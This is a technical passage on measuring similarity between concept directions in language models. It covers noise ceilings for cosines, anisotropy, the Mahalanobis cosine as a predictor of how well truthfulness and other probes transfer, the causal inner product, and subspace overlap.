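The cosine and its ceiling have to come from samples of the same size. If the 0.54 came from the full task sets, each direction would have half as much squared noise as in the split-half test, and its agreement would rise from *r* to 2*r* / (1 + *r*). The agreements would then be 0.90 and 0.78, the ceiling would be 0.84, and the corrected cosine would be only 0.65. Correcting a full-sample cosine with the half-sample ceiling therefore exaggerates the similarity.

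The correction assumes that the noise in one direction is independent of the noise in the other. If both task sets contain the same speakers or sentences, their peculiarities affect both directions and raise the observed cosine, and the corrected value can exceed 1. The correction also assumes that the two halves of a task set have independent errors. Noël's halves share their framing and agree almost perfectly, so the correction barely changes the low cosine between framings. It would treat wording as noise only if the two halves used different framings.

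For most of the vectors that Zeng and colleagues extracted, the split-half agreement was at least 0.91, so the correction would change little. The exceptions were the image vectors for emotion and left–right position in the models Emu3.5 and Liquid, where agreement ranged from 0.45 to 0.84. The cosine between the text and image vectors for emotion was only 0.09 in Emu3.5 and 0.02 in Liquid. Even assuming the lowest agreement in each case, the correction raises these values only to about 0.12 and 0.03, so noise can't explain why they are so low.

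A cosine with a vector from a larger sample can overstate split-half agreement, so it is not a substitute for it. Braun computed steering vectors from 25 random subsets of a task set at each size and compared them with a vector from 500 samples. For most task sets, the cosine exceeded 0.9 at 100 samples and 0.95 at 150. But if the subsets come from the same 500 samples, as Braun's description suggests, the two vectors share some of their noise, which raises the cosine. In that case, under the noise model above, a cosine of 0.9 at 100 samples corresponds to an agreement of only about 0.76 between two disjoint sets of 100.

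### Emotions in a speech model

Shared noise and the ceiling both matter in *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (Kuli, 2026), which compares emotion directions in Moshi, a speech model that can listen and talk at the same time. Kuli used 800 clips each of angry, happy, sad, surprised and neutral speech, recorded by ten speakers, and forced Moshi to produce each clip as its own output. The direction for an emotion is the average residual stream near the end of its clips minus the average for neutral clips.

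Kuli first built each direction from all ten speakers, then built it separately from each half of the speakers and compared the halves. At layer 24, angry from one half had a cosine of 0.65 with angry from the other half and 0.60 with surprise. Happy had a cosine of 0.60 with itself between halves and 0.59 with surprise. For these three emotions, changing the emotion lowered the cosine only slightly more than changing the speakers did. By contrast, sad's cosine with itself between halves was 0.58 higher than its cosine with the most similar other emotion.

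The angry and surprise directions are almost the same, as far as these recordings can show. Their cosine is only 0.60, but the reported margins imply that separate estimates of the surprise direction have a cosine of about 0.63, which puts the ceiling at 0.64 and the corrected cosine at about 0.94. The result for sad makes it unlikely that this similarity is only a general difference between emotional and neutral speech, because sad also has the neutral average subtracted. Something anger, happiness and surprise share, such as high arousal, fits better.

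The cosines between emotions were about a third lower when the two directions came from disjoint groups of five speakers than when both came from all ten. Kuli attributes this drop to speaker identity. Every speaker recorded every emotion, so the subtraction should cancel most of a speaker's voice, but each speaker's particular way of sounding neutral enters all four directions. Part of the drop probably occurs because five speakers give a noisier direction than ten. With a self-agreement of 0.64, directions from two separate groups of ten should agree about 1.22 times as closely as those from two groups of five. By that estimate, shared speakers account for closer to a fifth of the original similarity than a third.

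Moshi's representations distinguish angry from surprised speech even though the two emotions have nearly identical directions. At layer 24, a linear classifier separated them with 87.5% accuracy on speakers it had not seen. Both emotions lie far from neutral in almost the same direction, but the smaller difference between them is still large enough for the classifier to detect.

The difference was too small for steering. Kuli added the all-speaker directions at three layers while Moshi spoke 720 emotionally neutral sentences, and an emotion classifier scored the audio. The sad vector gave an average probability of 0.650 for sad, above the 0.448 for real sad speech. The angry vector reached 0.177, compared with 0.717 for real angry speech, and the surprise vector reached 0.136, compared with 0.458 for real surprised speech. For these two vectors, the classifier gave "happy" a higher probability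 than the intended emotion. Some of the shortfall for anger comes from Moshi itself, since real angry recordings kept only 40% of their angry score when Moshi re-rendered them. The evidence comes from one compressed model and one automatic classifier, with no human listeners.

### Low cosines between driving concepts

*Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite puzzle, in which directions that should agree mostly don't. The study covers six small models that take images and text. A driving simulator produced sets of images that differ in only one respect, with two task sets for each of four concepts. For example, the sets for presence varied whether a pedestrian or a traffic barrel was in the scene, and those for orientation varied whether a pedestrian or a bicycle faced left or right.

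Theodoridis and colleagues trained linear probes and compared their weights at the last layer, using only those applied to the last token. Probes trained on different task sets for the same concept generally had higher cosines than probes for different concepts, which serve as an unrelated-concept null. However, the cosine between the two orientation probes was at most 0.20 in every model. In InternVL3.5, the two presence probes were less similar to each other than in the other models, as were the two spatial probes.

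Noise may explain the result for orientation. On last-token activations at the same layer, probes identified a pedestrian's orientation only 61% to 67% of the time and a bicycle's 75% to 87%, compared with 50% for guessing. The cosine similarity between such probes may have a very low ceiling. Theodoridis and colleagues conclude that the probes did not capture the concept. Split-half agreements would show how much of the gap is due to noise. Training each probe ten times, as they did, doesn't show this, because all ten runs use the same images.

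Weak decoding can't explain the result for InternVL3.5, since its probes for presence and spatial position were 95% to nearly 100% accurate. Theodoridis and colleagues speculate that the model represents the particular object more than the general fact that something is there. They may be right, but the probes' weights could also be unstable despite the high accuracy, because each probe had 4,096 weights and 800 training images, so many different weight vectors could fit the same labels. The weights for the image tokens, which the comparison left out, may also encode part of the concept.

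The units of the weights may also affect the cosine. Before training on each task set, Theodoridis and colleagues divided each activation coordinate by its standard deviation in that set. They convert the weights back to the original units for steering, but describe the cosines as comparisons of the learned weights. Suppose the true direction is (1, 1) in both task sets, while the coordinates have standard deviations of (1, 10) in one and (10, 1) in the other. The learned weights are then proportional to (1, 10) and (10, 1), and their cosine is 0.20 even though the true directions are identical. Real standard deviations probably differ much less, but dividing each weight by its standard deviation before taking the cosine would rule out this effect.

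The low cosines could therefore result from separate representations, noisy probes, underdetermined weights or mismatched units. The study also tested InternVL3.5's pedestrian probe on real photographs, where it was 81.5% accurate. Those photographs also showed pedestrians, so the test doesn't establish whether the probe detects a barrel or which explanation applies to InternVL3.5.

### Anisotropy, centring and negative cosines

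Transformer activations tend to point in similar directions whatever the text, a property called anisotropy. In the middle layers of UniAR, Zeng and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.75 between random pairs of text activations. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) shows that such averages are far higher than evenly spread random data would give.

A high average cosine mostly reflects an offset common to all activations. *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) notes that the average approaches 1 when the data lie far from the origin and is 0 when their mean is zero, whatever the shape of the data. The usual remedy is to centre the activations by subtracting an overall mean. In UniAR, rescaling each activation to length 1 and centring reduced the average from 0.75 to 0.17.

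Centring is essential for comparing activations or class averages, but it leaves a difference of means unchanged because the offset cancels in the subtraction. A probe's weights don't change either if its constant term is free to absorb the offset. So the 0.75 doesn't mean that concept directions have a high chance level. As *IsoScore* (2021) points out, centring doesn't even out the variance across dimensions, so the problem of too few effective dimensions remains.

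Centring can also create negative cosines. In UniAR, text and image activations had an average cosine of 0.65 before centring and −0.17 after. Zeng and colleagues subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean, which puts the two groups on opposite sides of the origin. The negative value results from this choice of origin and doesn't mean that images and text represent opposite things.

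Removing a shared component has a similar effect. Kuli projected out the direction that best fits all four emotion vectors, and the cosine between angry and happy went from 0.69 to −0.56. This change is largely a mathematical consequence of the projection. After it, the remainders of the four unit vectors, weighted by each vector's original cosine with the removed direction, must sum to zero. Sad was only weakly aligned with that direction, so the weighted remainders of the other three nearly cancel. Three vectors of equal length that cancel exactly have pairwise cosines of −0.5. Removing the shared component also stopped the angry vector from making speech sound angry.

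*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) proves that cosines between random vectors are distributed symmetrically about zero, so a small negative cosine between unprocessed directions needs no explanation. If the cosine is strongly negative, the first thing to check is whether both groups subtracted in the same order, since a truth direction and a falsehood direction from the same data have a cosine of −1. If the order matches and nothing has been projected out of either direction, a strongly negative cosine means that moving an activation toward one concept's positive class also moves it toward the other's negative class.

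### Comparing across layers

Directions from different layers can have a low cosine because later blocks write the same concept along a new direction. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, built vectors to make a model mention in its reasoning that it had been given a hint to the answer. In Gemma-3 12B, the vectors for three of four kinds of hint had pairwise cosines of 0.49 to 0.82. When they varied the dataset instead, a vector from an early layer did not align with the others, although it had similar effects on behaviour.

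A group that compares two directions at every layer should report the cosine similarity at each one. If it reports only the highest value across 32 layers, it should also use the highest value across 32 layers for each sample in the null distribution.

### Near-zero, middling and high values

A near-zero cosine is informative only when both directions have high split-half agreement. In that case, it shows that the two extracted vectors share almost no component at that layer. The vectors may still track the same variable through different framings or have similar steering effects. In the middle layers of UniAR, the text and image vectors for size had a cosine of −0.02, yet the text vector had 73% of the image vector's steering effect on images.

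Middling values are the most likely to be misread, because 0.6 can be close to the ceiling, as it was for angry and surprise, or well below it. If two true directions have equal length and each consists of a common part and a separate part, with the separate parts orthogonal to the common part and to each other, their cosine is the common part's share of the squared length. A corrected cosine of 0.5 then means that half of the squared length is common, but it doesn't show whether the common part is the concept or a correlate present in both task sets.

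A high cosine, well above the null for unrelated concepts, is good evidence that two extractions produced nearly the same direction. That direction may still represent something broader than either label, as with the emotions. The two directions may also rank examples differently if the examples vary mainly along the small component in which the directions differ.

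## Weighting the comparison by the variation in the task data

A probe has thousands of weights, but the activations in a task set vary mostly along a few directions. The probe's components along those directions determine almost all the differences between the examples' scores. Weighting the cosine by the variation in the data makes these components count most, whereas the other components can outweigh them in the plain cosine.

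### The weighted cosine as a correlation

The weighted cosine of two vectors *u* and *v* puts a symmetric matrix *M* inside each dot product:

$$\cos_M(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot Mv}{\sqrt{(u\cdot Mu)\,(v\cdot Mv)}}$$

If *M* is the identity matrix, this is the plain cosine. The Mahalanobis cosine sets *M* to the covariance of the task data, $\Sigma_h$. To see what it measures, let *m* be the mean activation. An example's score on *u* then differs from the average score by *u*·(*h* − *m*), and the covariance between the two probes' scores is

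$$\mathbb{E}\left[u^\top (h-m)(h-m)^\top v\right] = u^\top \Sigma_h\, v$$

Putting *u* in both places gives the variance of *u*'s scores. The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore the covariance of the two sets of scores divided by the product of their standard deviations, which is their correlation. One can calculate it without any matrix by scoring every example with both probes and correlating the scores.

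Suppose the activations have variance 100 along the first coordinate and 0.01 along the second, with no covariance between them. For the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5), the numerator is 100 × 1 × 1 + 0.01 × 5 × (−5) = 99.75. Each probe's scores have variance 100.25, so the Mahalanobis cosine is 99.75 / 100.25 ≈ 0.995.

| Probes | Plain cosine | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 5) and (1, −5) | −0.92 | 0.995 |
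| (0.3, 5) and (−0.3, 5) | 0.99 | −0.95 |

In both rows, the plain cosine depends mainly on the second coordinate, where the weights are largest, while the scores depend mainly on the first, where the data vary. As a result, the probes (1, 5) and (1, −5) rank the examples in nearly the same order despite pointing in almost opposite directions. For (0.3, 5) and (−0.3, 5), the cosine is close to 1, but the rankings are nearly reversed.

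The result depends on the task set as well as the probes. If another task set had variance 0.01 along the first coordinate and 100 along the second, (1, 5) and (1, −5) would have a Mahalanobis cosine of almost exactly −1. Comparing a truth direction from cities with one from arithmetic can therefore give two different values, depending on which set's covariance is used, so a report should specify the set.

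The Mahalanobis cosine doesn't depend on the units of the coordinates. If we shrink a coordinate tenfold, a probe needs a weight ten times as large on it to give the same scores, so the correlation between two probes' scores doesn't change. The cosine uses the covariance, whereas the Mahalanobis distance uses its inverse. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte explain that this is because the distance compares data points, while the cosine compares probe weights, which change in the opposite way when the units change.

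Differences of means change with the units as data points do, so the inverse covariance is the natural weighting for them. The cosine between two mean differences weighted by $\Sigma_h^{-1}$ equals the cosine between the corresponding probes $\Sigma_h^{-1}\Delta\mu$ weighted by $\Sigma_h$. Neither weighting accounts for how the model's output responds to steering vectors.

### Predicting how well a probe transfers

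Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) provide the main evidence for the Mahalanobis cosine in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They trained logistic-regression probes on several kinds of honest and dishonest text at layer 33 of Llama-3.3-70B. For each pair of task sets, they tested the probe from one set on the other and compared its AUROC with the Mahalanobis cosine between the two sets' probes, which weights the comparison by the covariance of the test data. A linear fit of AUROC on the Mahalanobis cosine had an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the plain cosine. In earlier work on truthfulness probes, Azizian and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.59 between plain cosine and transfer, which corresponds to an R² of 0.35.

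The plain cosine does worse partly because its relationship with AUROC is curved. When Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues compared only the order of the pairs, using the squared rank correlation, the gap narrowed to 0.95 for the weighted cosine against 0.75 for the plain one. But the plain cosine was near zero for most pairs, whether or not the probe transferred, so it did not distinguish the probe for definitions, which reached an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts, from the probe for sycophantic lies, which reached 0.60 on definitions.

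Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues attribute these low cosines to noise in the dimensions where activations barely vary. They put the effective dimensionality of their data at under 100 in one place and under 200 in another, out of 8,192 dimensions. The training labels hardly constrain a probe's weights along the low-variance directions, and they used weak regularisation, which allows those weights to be large.

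Weighting by variance can greatly change the measured similarity, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose two probes both have a weight of 1 along each of 100 directions, and independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.5 along each of the remaining 8,092. The shared weights contribute 100 to the dot product, but the noise raises each probe's squared length to about 2,123, so the plain cosine is about 0.05. If the activations have variance 1 along the 100 directions and 0.001 along the others, the noise adds only about 2 to each probe's score variance of 100, so the Mahalanobis cosine is about 0.98.

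Simulations gave similar results. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues generated labelled data from five distributions, some heavy-tailed or skewed, in 500 to 1,000 dimensions, and built probes at various angles to a trained probe. Across the five distributions, the R² was at least 0.957 for the Mahalanobis cosine and ranged from 0.012 to 0.553 for the plain cosine.

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte then repeated the test on 24 datasets. Ten concerned truthfulness, six concerned the gender of a text's author or subject, and eight were standard language benchmarks for tasks such as sentiment, topic and reading comprehension. They split each target set in half. They used one half to train the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and the other half to measure the transferred probe's AUROC.

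| Model, concept and layer | R², Mahalanobis cosine | R², plain cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness, layers 20, 50 and 65 | 0.96 to 0.99 | about 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender, layer 33 | 0.98 | 0.72 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, language benchmarks, layer 33 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 |

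For the same model, layer and concept, the plain cosine has an R² of 0.56 in the February study and 0.44 in the June one, while the Mahalanobis cosine has 0.98 in both. A likely reason is that the June study trained each probe on only half of a set, while the February study used five-fold cross-validation, which trains on 80%. Less data makes the weights noisier along the low-variance directions, which lowers the plain cosine but barely affects the probes' scores. Regularisation may also have differed, and neither study tested these explanations. Either way, the R² of a plain cosine depends on how the probes were fitted as well as on the concepts.

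The plain cosine may work better for differences of means, whose noise is largest where the data vary most. In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), the absolute cosine between the mean differences of hallucination datasets correlated with transfer AUROC at *r* = 0.86 (R² = 0.74). However, this comes from only six transfers, so even if they were independent, the 95% confidence interval for *r* would run from about 0.16 to 0.98. They probably aren't, because a transfer from dataset A to dataset B has the same plain cosine as one from B to A. The absolute value also discards the sign, so this measure can't predict that a probe will rank examples in reverse.

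### Why the relationship is almost a straight line

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte derive the relationship for a target set with equally many positive and negative examples. Let Δμ be the difference of means on that set, $\Sigma_W$ its within-class covariance, and *w* a probe from any other source. The probe's signal-to-noise ratio *s* is the gap between the two classes' average scores, in units of the within-class standard deviation:

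$$s = \frac{w\cdot\Delta\mu}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_W\,w}}$$

If the scores in each class are normally distributed, *s* determines the AUROC. Take the score of a random positive example minus that of a random negative one. This difference has mean *w*·Δμ, and its variance is the sum of the two classes' variances, which is $2\,w^\top\Sigma_W w$. The AUROC is the probability that the difference is positive:

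$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right)$$

where Φ(*x*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *x*. In the earlier two-dimensional example, *s* was 2 along the difference of means and 2.83 along the Fisher probe, which is how the AUROCs came to 0.92 and 0.98.

The Mahalanobis cosine also depends on *s*. Take as the reference the target set's own Fisher probe, $w^* = \Sigma_W^{-1}\Delta\mu$, and let *D* be its signal-to-noise ratio, the highest that any probe can reach on this set. Scale *w* so that its scores have a within-class variance of 1, which makes *w*·Δμ equal to *s*. With balanced classes, the total covariance is $\Sigma_h = \Sigma_W + \tfrac14\Delta\mu\,\Delta\mu^\top$. Since $\Sigma_W w^* = \Delta\mu$ and $\Delta\mu\cdot w^* = D^2$, the three terms of the weighted cosine are

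$$w^\top\Sigma_h w^* = s\left(1+\tfrac{D^2}{4}\right),\qquad w^\top\Sigma_h w = 1+\tfrac{s^2}{4},\qquad w^{*\top}\Sigma_h w^* = D^2\left(1+\tfrac{D^2}{4}\right)$$

Dividing the cross term by the square roots of the other two gives

$$\cos_{\Sigma_h}(w,w^*) = \frac{s}{D}\sqrt{\frac{1+D^2/4}{1+s^2/4}}\;\longrightarrow\;\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}\quad\text{as } D\to\infty$$

If we code the labels as 0 and 1, the limit *s*/√(4 + *s*²) is the correlation between the tested probe's scores and the labels. The full formula is this correlation divided by the reference probe's correlation with the labels. When *D* is very large, the reference probe's scores correlate almost perfectly with the labels, so the Mahalanobis cosine measures how closely the tested probe's scores follow the labels. AUROC measures nearly the same thing on a different scale.

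| *s* | Mahalanobis cosine (large *D*) | AUROC | Straight line, 0.5 + 0.564 × cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

The slope of the line, 0.564 or 1/√π, is the slope of the true curve at *s* = 0. As *s* grows, the cosine and the AUROC both level off toward 1, so the curve of one against the other stays nearly straight until close to the top. The line would reach an impossible AUROC of 1.06 at a cosine of 1, but the curve flattens, and raising the cosine from 0.83 to 1 adds less than 0.02 to the AUROC. Changing the sign of *s* changes the sign of the cosine and reflects the AUROC about 0.5, so a cosine of −0.45 corresponds to an AUROC of 0.24.

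Assuming normal scores seems reasonable for these data. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte found that 73% of the score distributions they checked had a skewness within ±0.5, and the relationship stayed close to linear in simulations with clearly non-normal scores.

### Conditions under which the relationship breaks down

Even covariances that look similar can give different results. When Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte used the within-class covariance instead of the total covariance, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.83. With the within-class covariance, the weighted cosine is *s*/*D*, which keeps rising in proportion to *s* while the AUROC levels off. It also depends on each task set's *D*, so sets with the same AUROC can have different cosines.

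R² fell to 0.79 when the reference was a difference of means, because the derivation requires $\Sigma_W w^* = \Delta\mu$, which the mean difference doesn't generally satisfy. The reference therefore has to be close to the Fisher probe. The logistic probes in the study were close enough, since replacing them with Fisher probes changed R² by less than 0.05. The direction under test can still be a difference of means, because the formula holds for any *w*.

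The formula also depends on *D* when the classes overlap heavily. The slope at *s* = 0 is about 0.25 for *D* = 1, 0.40 for *D* = 2 and 0.47 for *D* = 3, compared with the limit of 0.564. In synthetic data with *D* between 0.1 and 2, each task set produced a nearly straight line, but the slopes varied so much that a single line fitted to all the sets had an R² of only 0.67.

Class imbalance changes the slope too. π(1 − π) replaces the ¼ in the formula, where π is the share of positive examples. In synthetic data with shares from 0.4% to 50%, these changes in slope lowered the overall R² to 0.84. A correlation with the labels shrinks when one label is rare, but AUROC does not depend on the class proportions. For large *D*, a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.71 on balanced data and about 0.20 when 1% of the examples are positive. A detector for rare behaviour could therefore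 look much less aligned than it is, unless one balances the classes before computing the covariance.

Keeping only the variance of each coordinate and ignoring the covariances between them removes most of the benefit of the weighting, although it avoids storing a matrix with 67 million entries for Llama-3.3-70B. With a diagonal covariance, R² fell from 0.98 to 0.44 for truthfulness at layer 33, and from 0.94 to 0.002 for the language benchmarks. This happens because the main directions of variation usually combine many coordinates. If two coordinates each have variance 1 and a covariance of 0.99, the probes (1, 0) and (0, 1) give almost the same scores, but a diagonal covariance would make them orthogonal. Standardising each coordinate before training doesn't solve this problem. Ledoit–Wolf shrinkage, which stabilises a covariance estimate by blending it with a multiple of the identity matrix,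 gave almost the same results as the full covariance.

### Implausibly large class separations

The near-universal slope depends on *D* being large. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte estimated values between 22 and 2,725 standard deviations on their task sets, all above the value of about 20 at which the slope comes within 0.5% of its limit. These estimates are very unlikely to be the real separations between the classes. A separation of 4.4 standard deviations is enough for a probe to reach an AUROC of 0.999, and at 22 it would essentially never misrank a pair.

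This is probably because every task set had fewer training examples than dimensions. The training halves ranged from fewer than 200 examples to about 2,000, while each Llama-3.3-70B activation has 8,192 dimensions. With so few examples, there are usually directions along which the examples within each class don't vary but the class averages differ. The separation along such a direction is infinite unless one adds a constant to the covariance. The Fisher probes in the study used a constant of only 10⁻⁶, so the estimates of *D* probably reflect that constant and the sample size more than the model's representation of the concept.

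This makes the high R² less surprising, but it does not invalidate the predictions, because the AUROC came from the other half of the data. If the reference probe fits its training labels almost perfectly, its scores on those examples nearly match the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine on the same examples is then close to the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. In effect, the study compares how well the transferred probe separates the classes in one half of a dataset with how well it separates them in the other half.

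Small samples could also partly explain the common slope. With many more examples than dimensions, the estimated *D* would approach its true value, which might be 3 to 5 for tasks that a probe can solve almost perfectly. At *D* = 3, the slope near zero is about a sixth lower than the limit, so different task sets would no longer fall on exactly the same line.

An overfitted reference also makes it harder to tell how closely two probes agree on new text. Correlating their scores on examples not used to train either probe measures this agreement.

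### Why it is not independent evidence

The prediction requires labelled examples from the target task set to train the reference probe, a limitation that Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte acknowledge. But anyone with those labels can run the transferred probe on the same examples and measure its AUROC directly. A Mahalanobis cosine of 0.8 with the target set's own probe and an AUROC of 0.97 on that set therefore describe the same result, so one doesn't independently confirm the other.

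The measure is more useful for explaining transfer results. Suppose a probe transfers well even though its plain cosine with the target set's own probe is only 0.05. A high Mahalanobis cosine shows that the two probes disagree in directions along which the target examples barely vary. It doesn't show what the probes have in common.

One can also compare two existing probes on unlabelled text, since computing the covariance doesn't require labels. This shows whether the probes rank the text similarly, but not whether either ranking is correct. For example, two truth probes that both respond mainly to sentence length would have highly correlated scores. Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte suggest, but have not tested, finding the reference with an unsupervised method, such as searching for a direction that assigns consistent truth values to statements and their negations. This would allow a prediction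 without target labels, but the prediction could only be as good as the direction the search found.

### Weighting by the vocabulary instead of the data

The causal inner product of Park and colleagues takes its weights from the model's vocabulary. At the last layer, a model scores each possible next token *y* by the dot product of the activation with an output vector γ(*y*). Park and colleagues represent a concept such as gender by the differences between the output vectors of word pairs like "king" and "queen". They call two concepts causally separable if each can vary freely while the other stays fixed, as gender and language can, and they require an inner product that makes separable concepts orthogonal. Nguyen and Leng (2025), in *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation*, restate the one that Park and colleagues use:

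$$\langle \gamma_a,\gamma_b\rangle = \gamma_a^\top\,\text{Cov}(\gamma)^{-1}\,\gamma_b$$

Cov(γ) is the covariance of the output vectors over the whole vocabulary. Whitening multiplies vectors by Cov(γ)^(−1/2), which gives the vocabulary's output vectors equal variance in every direction.

For vectors added to the activations, the matching weight is Cov(γ) itself. If we ignore the normalisation that most models apply before the output, adding *u* at the last layer changes the score of token *y* by *u*·γ(*y*). With *M* = Cov(γ), the weighted cosine of *u* and *v* is therefore the correlation, across all tokens, between the score changes they cause. The Mahalanobis cosine has the same form but uses task examples instead of tokens.

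A model has only one such matrix for all tasks, so it can't show that two truth directions agree on cities but disagree on arithmetic, as the covariance of each task set can. The theory also defines a concept through pairs of single tokens, which Nguyen and Leng consider too restrictive because no single token makes "The earth is flat" untruthful. Word pairs can also be ambiguous, because "king" and "queen", for example, differ in gender, first letter and rank in a deck of cards. Nguyen and Leng estimate directions by summing the differences between activations for contrasting prompts. Whitening is one optional way to set the lengths of those differences before summing them.

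Park and colleagues supported their framework by showing that separable concepts are nearly orthogonal under the causal inner product. Golechha, Bushnaq and Nandi (2024), in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, object that almost everything is nearly orthogonal under it. They took the code from a follow-up study by Park's group, which examined hierarchical concepts in Gemma-2B, and ran it on concepts that should not have shown the same structure. Joy and sadness were roughly orthogonal, although one might expect opposites to have a negative cosine. Categories made of random, unrelated objects were also roughly orthogonal, and the pattern persisted when random numbers replaced the trained output vectors.

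Their explanation begins with a vocabulary of six tokens in six dimensions, where whitening can make all six output vectors orthogonal. If we invent one category of tokens a, b and c and another of d, e and f, the sums of their vectors are also orthogonal, even though the categories mean nothing. A real vocabulary has many more tokens than dimensions, so the vectors can't all be exactly orthogonal. But the cosine between random vectors in Gemma-2B's 2,048 dimensions has a standard deviation of only 0.022, so we would expect near-orthogonality by default.

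Park's group later compared hierarchical concepts with a random baseline and showed that the vector for "mammal" minus the vector for "animal" is nearly orthogonal to the vector for "animal". Lee and colleagues argue that the contrast with random vectors is largely trivial. If a random vector *r* replaces "animal", the dot product of (mammal − *r*) with *r* equals the near-zero dot product of "mammal" with *r* minus the squared length of *r*, which is not near zero. The baseline is therefore far from orthogonal by construction, which makes the real concepts look unusually orthogonal.

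The objection is convincing about near-zero values, but it doesn't apply to values well away from zero. In *When Language Representations Interact*, Marinov, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use the causal inner product to compare directions for all 28 pairs of eight Germanic and Romance languages in three models. They found that directions for pairs with no language in common were mostly nearly orthogonal. They concede that whitening in high dimensions could produce this, so they interpret only the exceptions, which tend to involve related languages. But related languages also share spellings, and languages that a model represents poorly showed larger values too, so the exceptions may not all reflect a similarity in meaning or grammar.

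The Mahalanobis cosine weights probes by the task covariance, which concentrates the comparison on the few directions where the data vary and makes chance cosines larger. Whitening the vocabulary has the opposite effect, because it spreads the variance evenly over all the dimensions and makes chance cosines as small as possible. For randomly oriented vectors, the standard deviation of the Mahalanobis cosine is about 1/√$d_{\text{eff}}$. With 100 effective dimensions this is 0.1, compared with 0.011 for the plain cosine in 8,192 dimensions, so a value of 0.15 is consistent with chance under the weighted measure but far outside the chance range under the plain one. For fitted probes, a null distribution from shuffled labels has to use the same weighting as the real comparison.

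## Comparing subspaces when a concept has several directions

Cosine similarity compares one vector per task set, but a concept may be readable along several directions. Two probes can then learn different mixtures of those directions and have a low cosine similarity even though both lie in the same subspace.

Suppose true statements average 6 units higher than false ones on each of two coordinates, for statements about both cities and arithmetic. The city statements have a within-class variance of 1 in the first coordinate and 20 in the second, and the arithmetic statements have the reverse. With no covariance between the coordinates, the Fisher probe divides each coordinate's mean difference by its variance, so it points along (1, 0.05) for cities and (0.05, 1) for arithmetic. The cosine between the two probes is 0.10. Each probe has an AUROC of nearly 1 on the statements it was trained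 on and 0.84 on the others. Training on both sets together would give a probe along (1, 1), which has an AUROC of 0.97 on each set.

Comparing differences of means would resolve this example, because both differences are (6, 6). But if truth mainly raised the first coordinate in one set and the second coordinate in the other, we would have to compare the planes that contain the directions instead.

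### Principal angles and overlap

Take two subspaces with *k* dimensions each. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one and any vector in the other. The second is the smallest angle between vectors at right angles to that first pair, and so on up to the *k*-th. To compute them, choose *k* vectors of length 1 at right angles to one another in each subspace, and make them the columns of two matrices, *A* and *B*. The singular values $\sigma_1,\dots,\sigma_k$ of $A^\top B$ are the cosines of the principal angles, and their mean square measures the overlap:

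$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sigma_i^2$$

The overlap is 1 for identical subspaces and 0 for orthogonal ones. For *k* = 1 it is the square of the ordinary cosine.

Two random *k*-dimensional subspaces of a *d*-dimensional space have an expected overlap of *k*/*d*. As with the chance level for single cosines, this is because each squared coordinate of a random unit vector averages 1/*d*, so projecting the vector onto *k* axes keeps *k*/*d* of its squared length on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the expected overlap is 0.002 for *k* = 8 and 0.12 for *k* = 500.

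The choice of *k* can change the conclusion. Suppose activations have four dimensions and each task set yields a list of directions, strongest first. The city directions are the four coordinate axes in order. The arithmetic directions are (0, 1, 0, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.8, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0.8, 0, −0.6, 0). With *k* = 2, the cosines of the principal angles are 1 and 0.6, so the overlap is (1 + 0.36) / 2 = 0.68.

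| *k* | Overlap | Chance, *k*/*d* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 |

The overlap is almost the same for *k* = 2 and *k* = 3, but 0.67 is the lowest possible value for *k* = 3, because any two three-dimensional subspaces of a four-dimensional space share at least a plane. A comparison should therefore report the overlap over a range of *k*, along with the chance level for each *k*.

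As with single cosines, subspaces fitted to shuffled labels give a more realistic baseline than randomly oriented ones. If the activations varied in only 100 of the 4,096 dimensions, two unrelated 20-dimensional subspaces within those 100 would have an average overlap of 0.20, compared with 0.005 for random subspaces of the full space.

### Extracting several directions by iterative projection

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which *Null It Out* (2020) introduced for removing attributes such as gender from text representations, finds several directions for one concept:

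1. Train a linear classifier for the concept and scale its weight vector *w* to length 1.
2. Replace each activation *h* with *h* − (*w*·*h*)*w*, which removes the component along *w*.
3. Train a new classifier on the result, and repeat for a chosen number of rounds.

Each new weight vector is at right angles to the earlier ones, because the data no longer vary along those.

The number of useful INLP rounds can differ from the number of dimensions in the concept. In the city statements above, the first round removes the direction (1, 0.05). The remaining direction, (−0.05, 1), still separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.82, because the first probe isn't parallel to the difference between the class means and removing it leaves part of that difference behind. INLP therefore finds two truth directions, even though the class means differ along only one vector, (6, 6).

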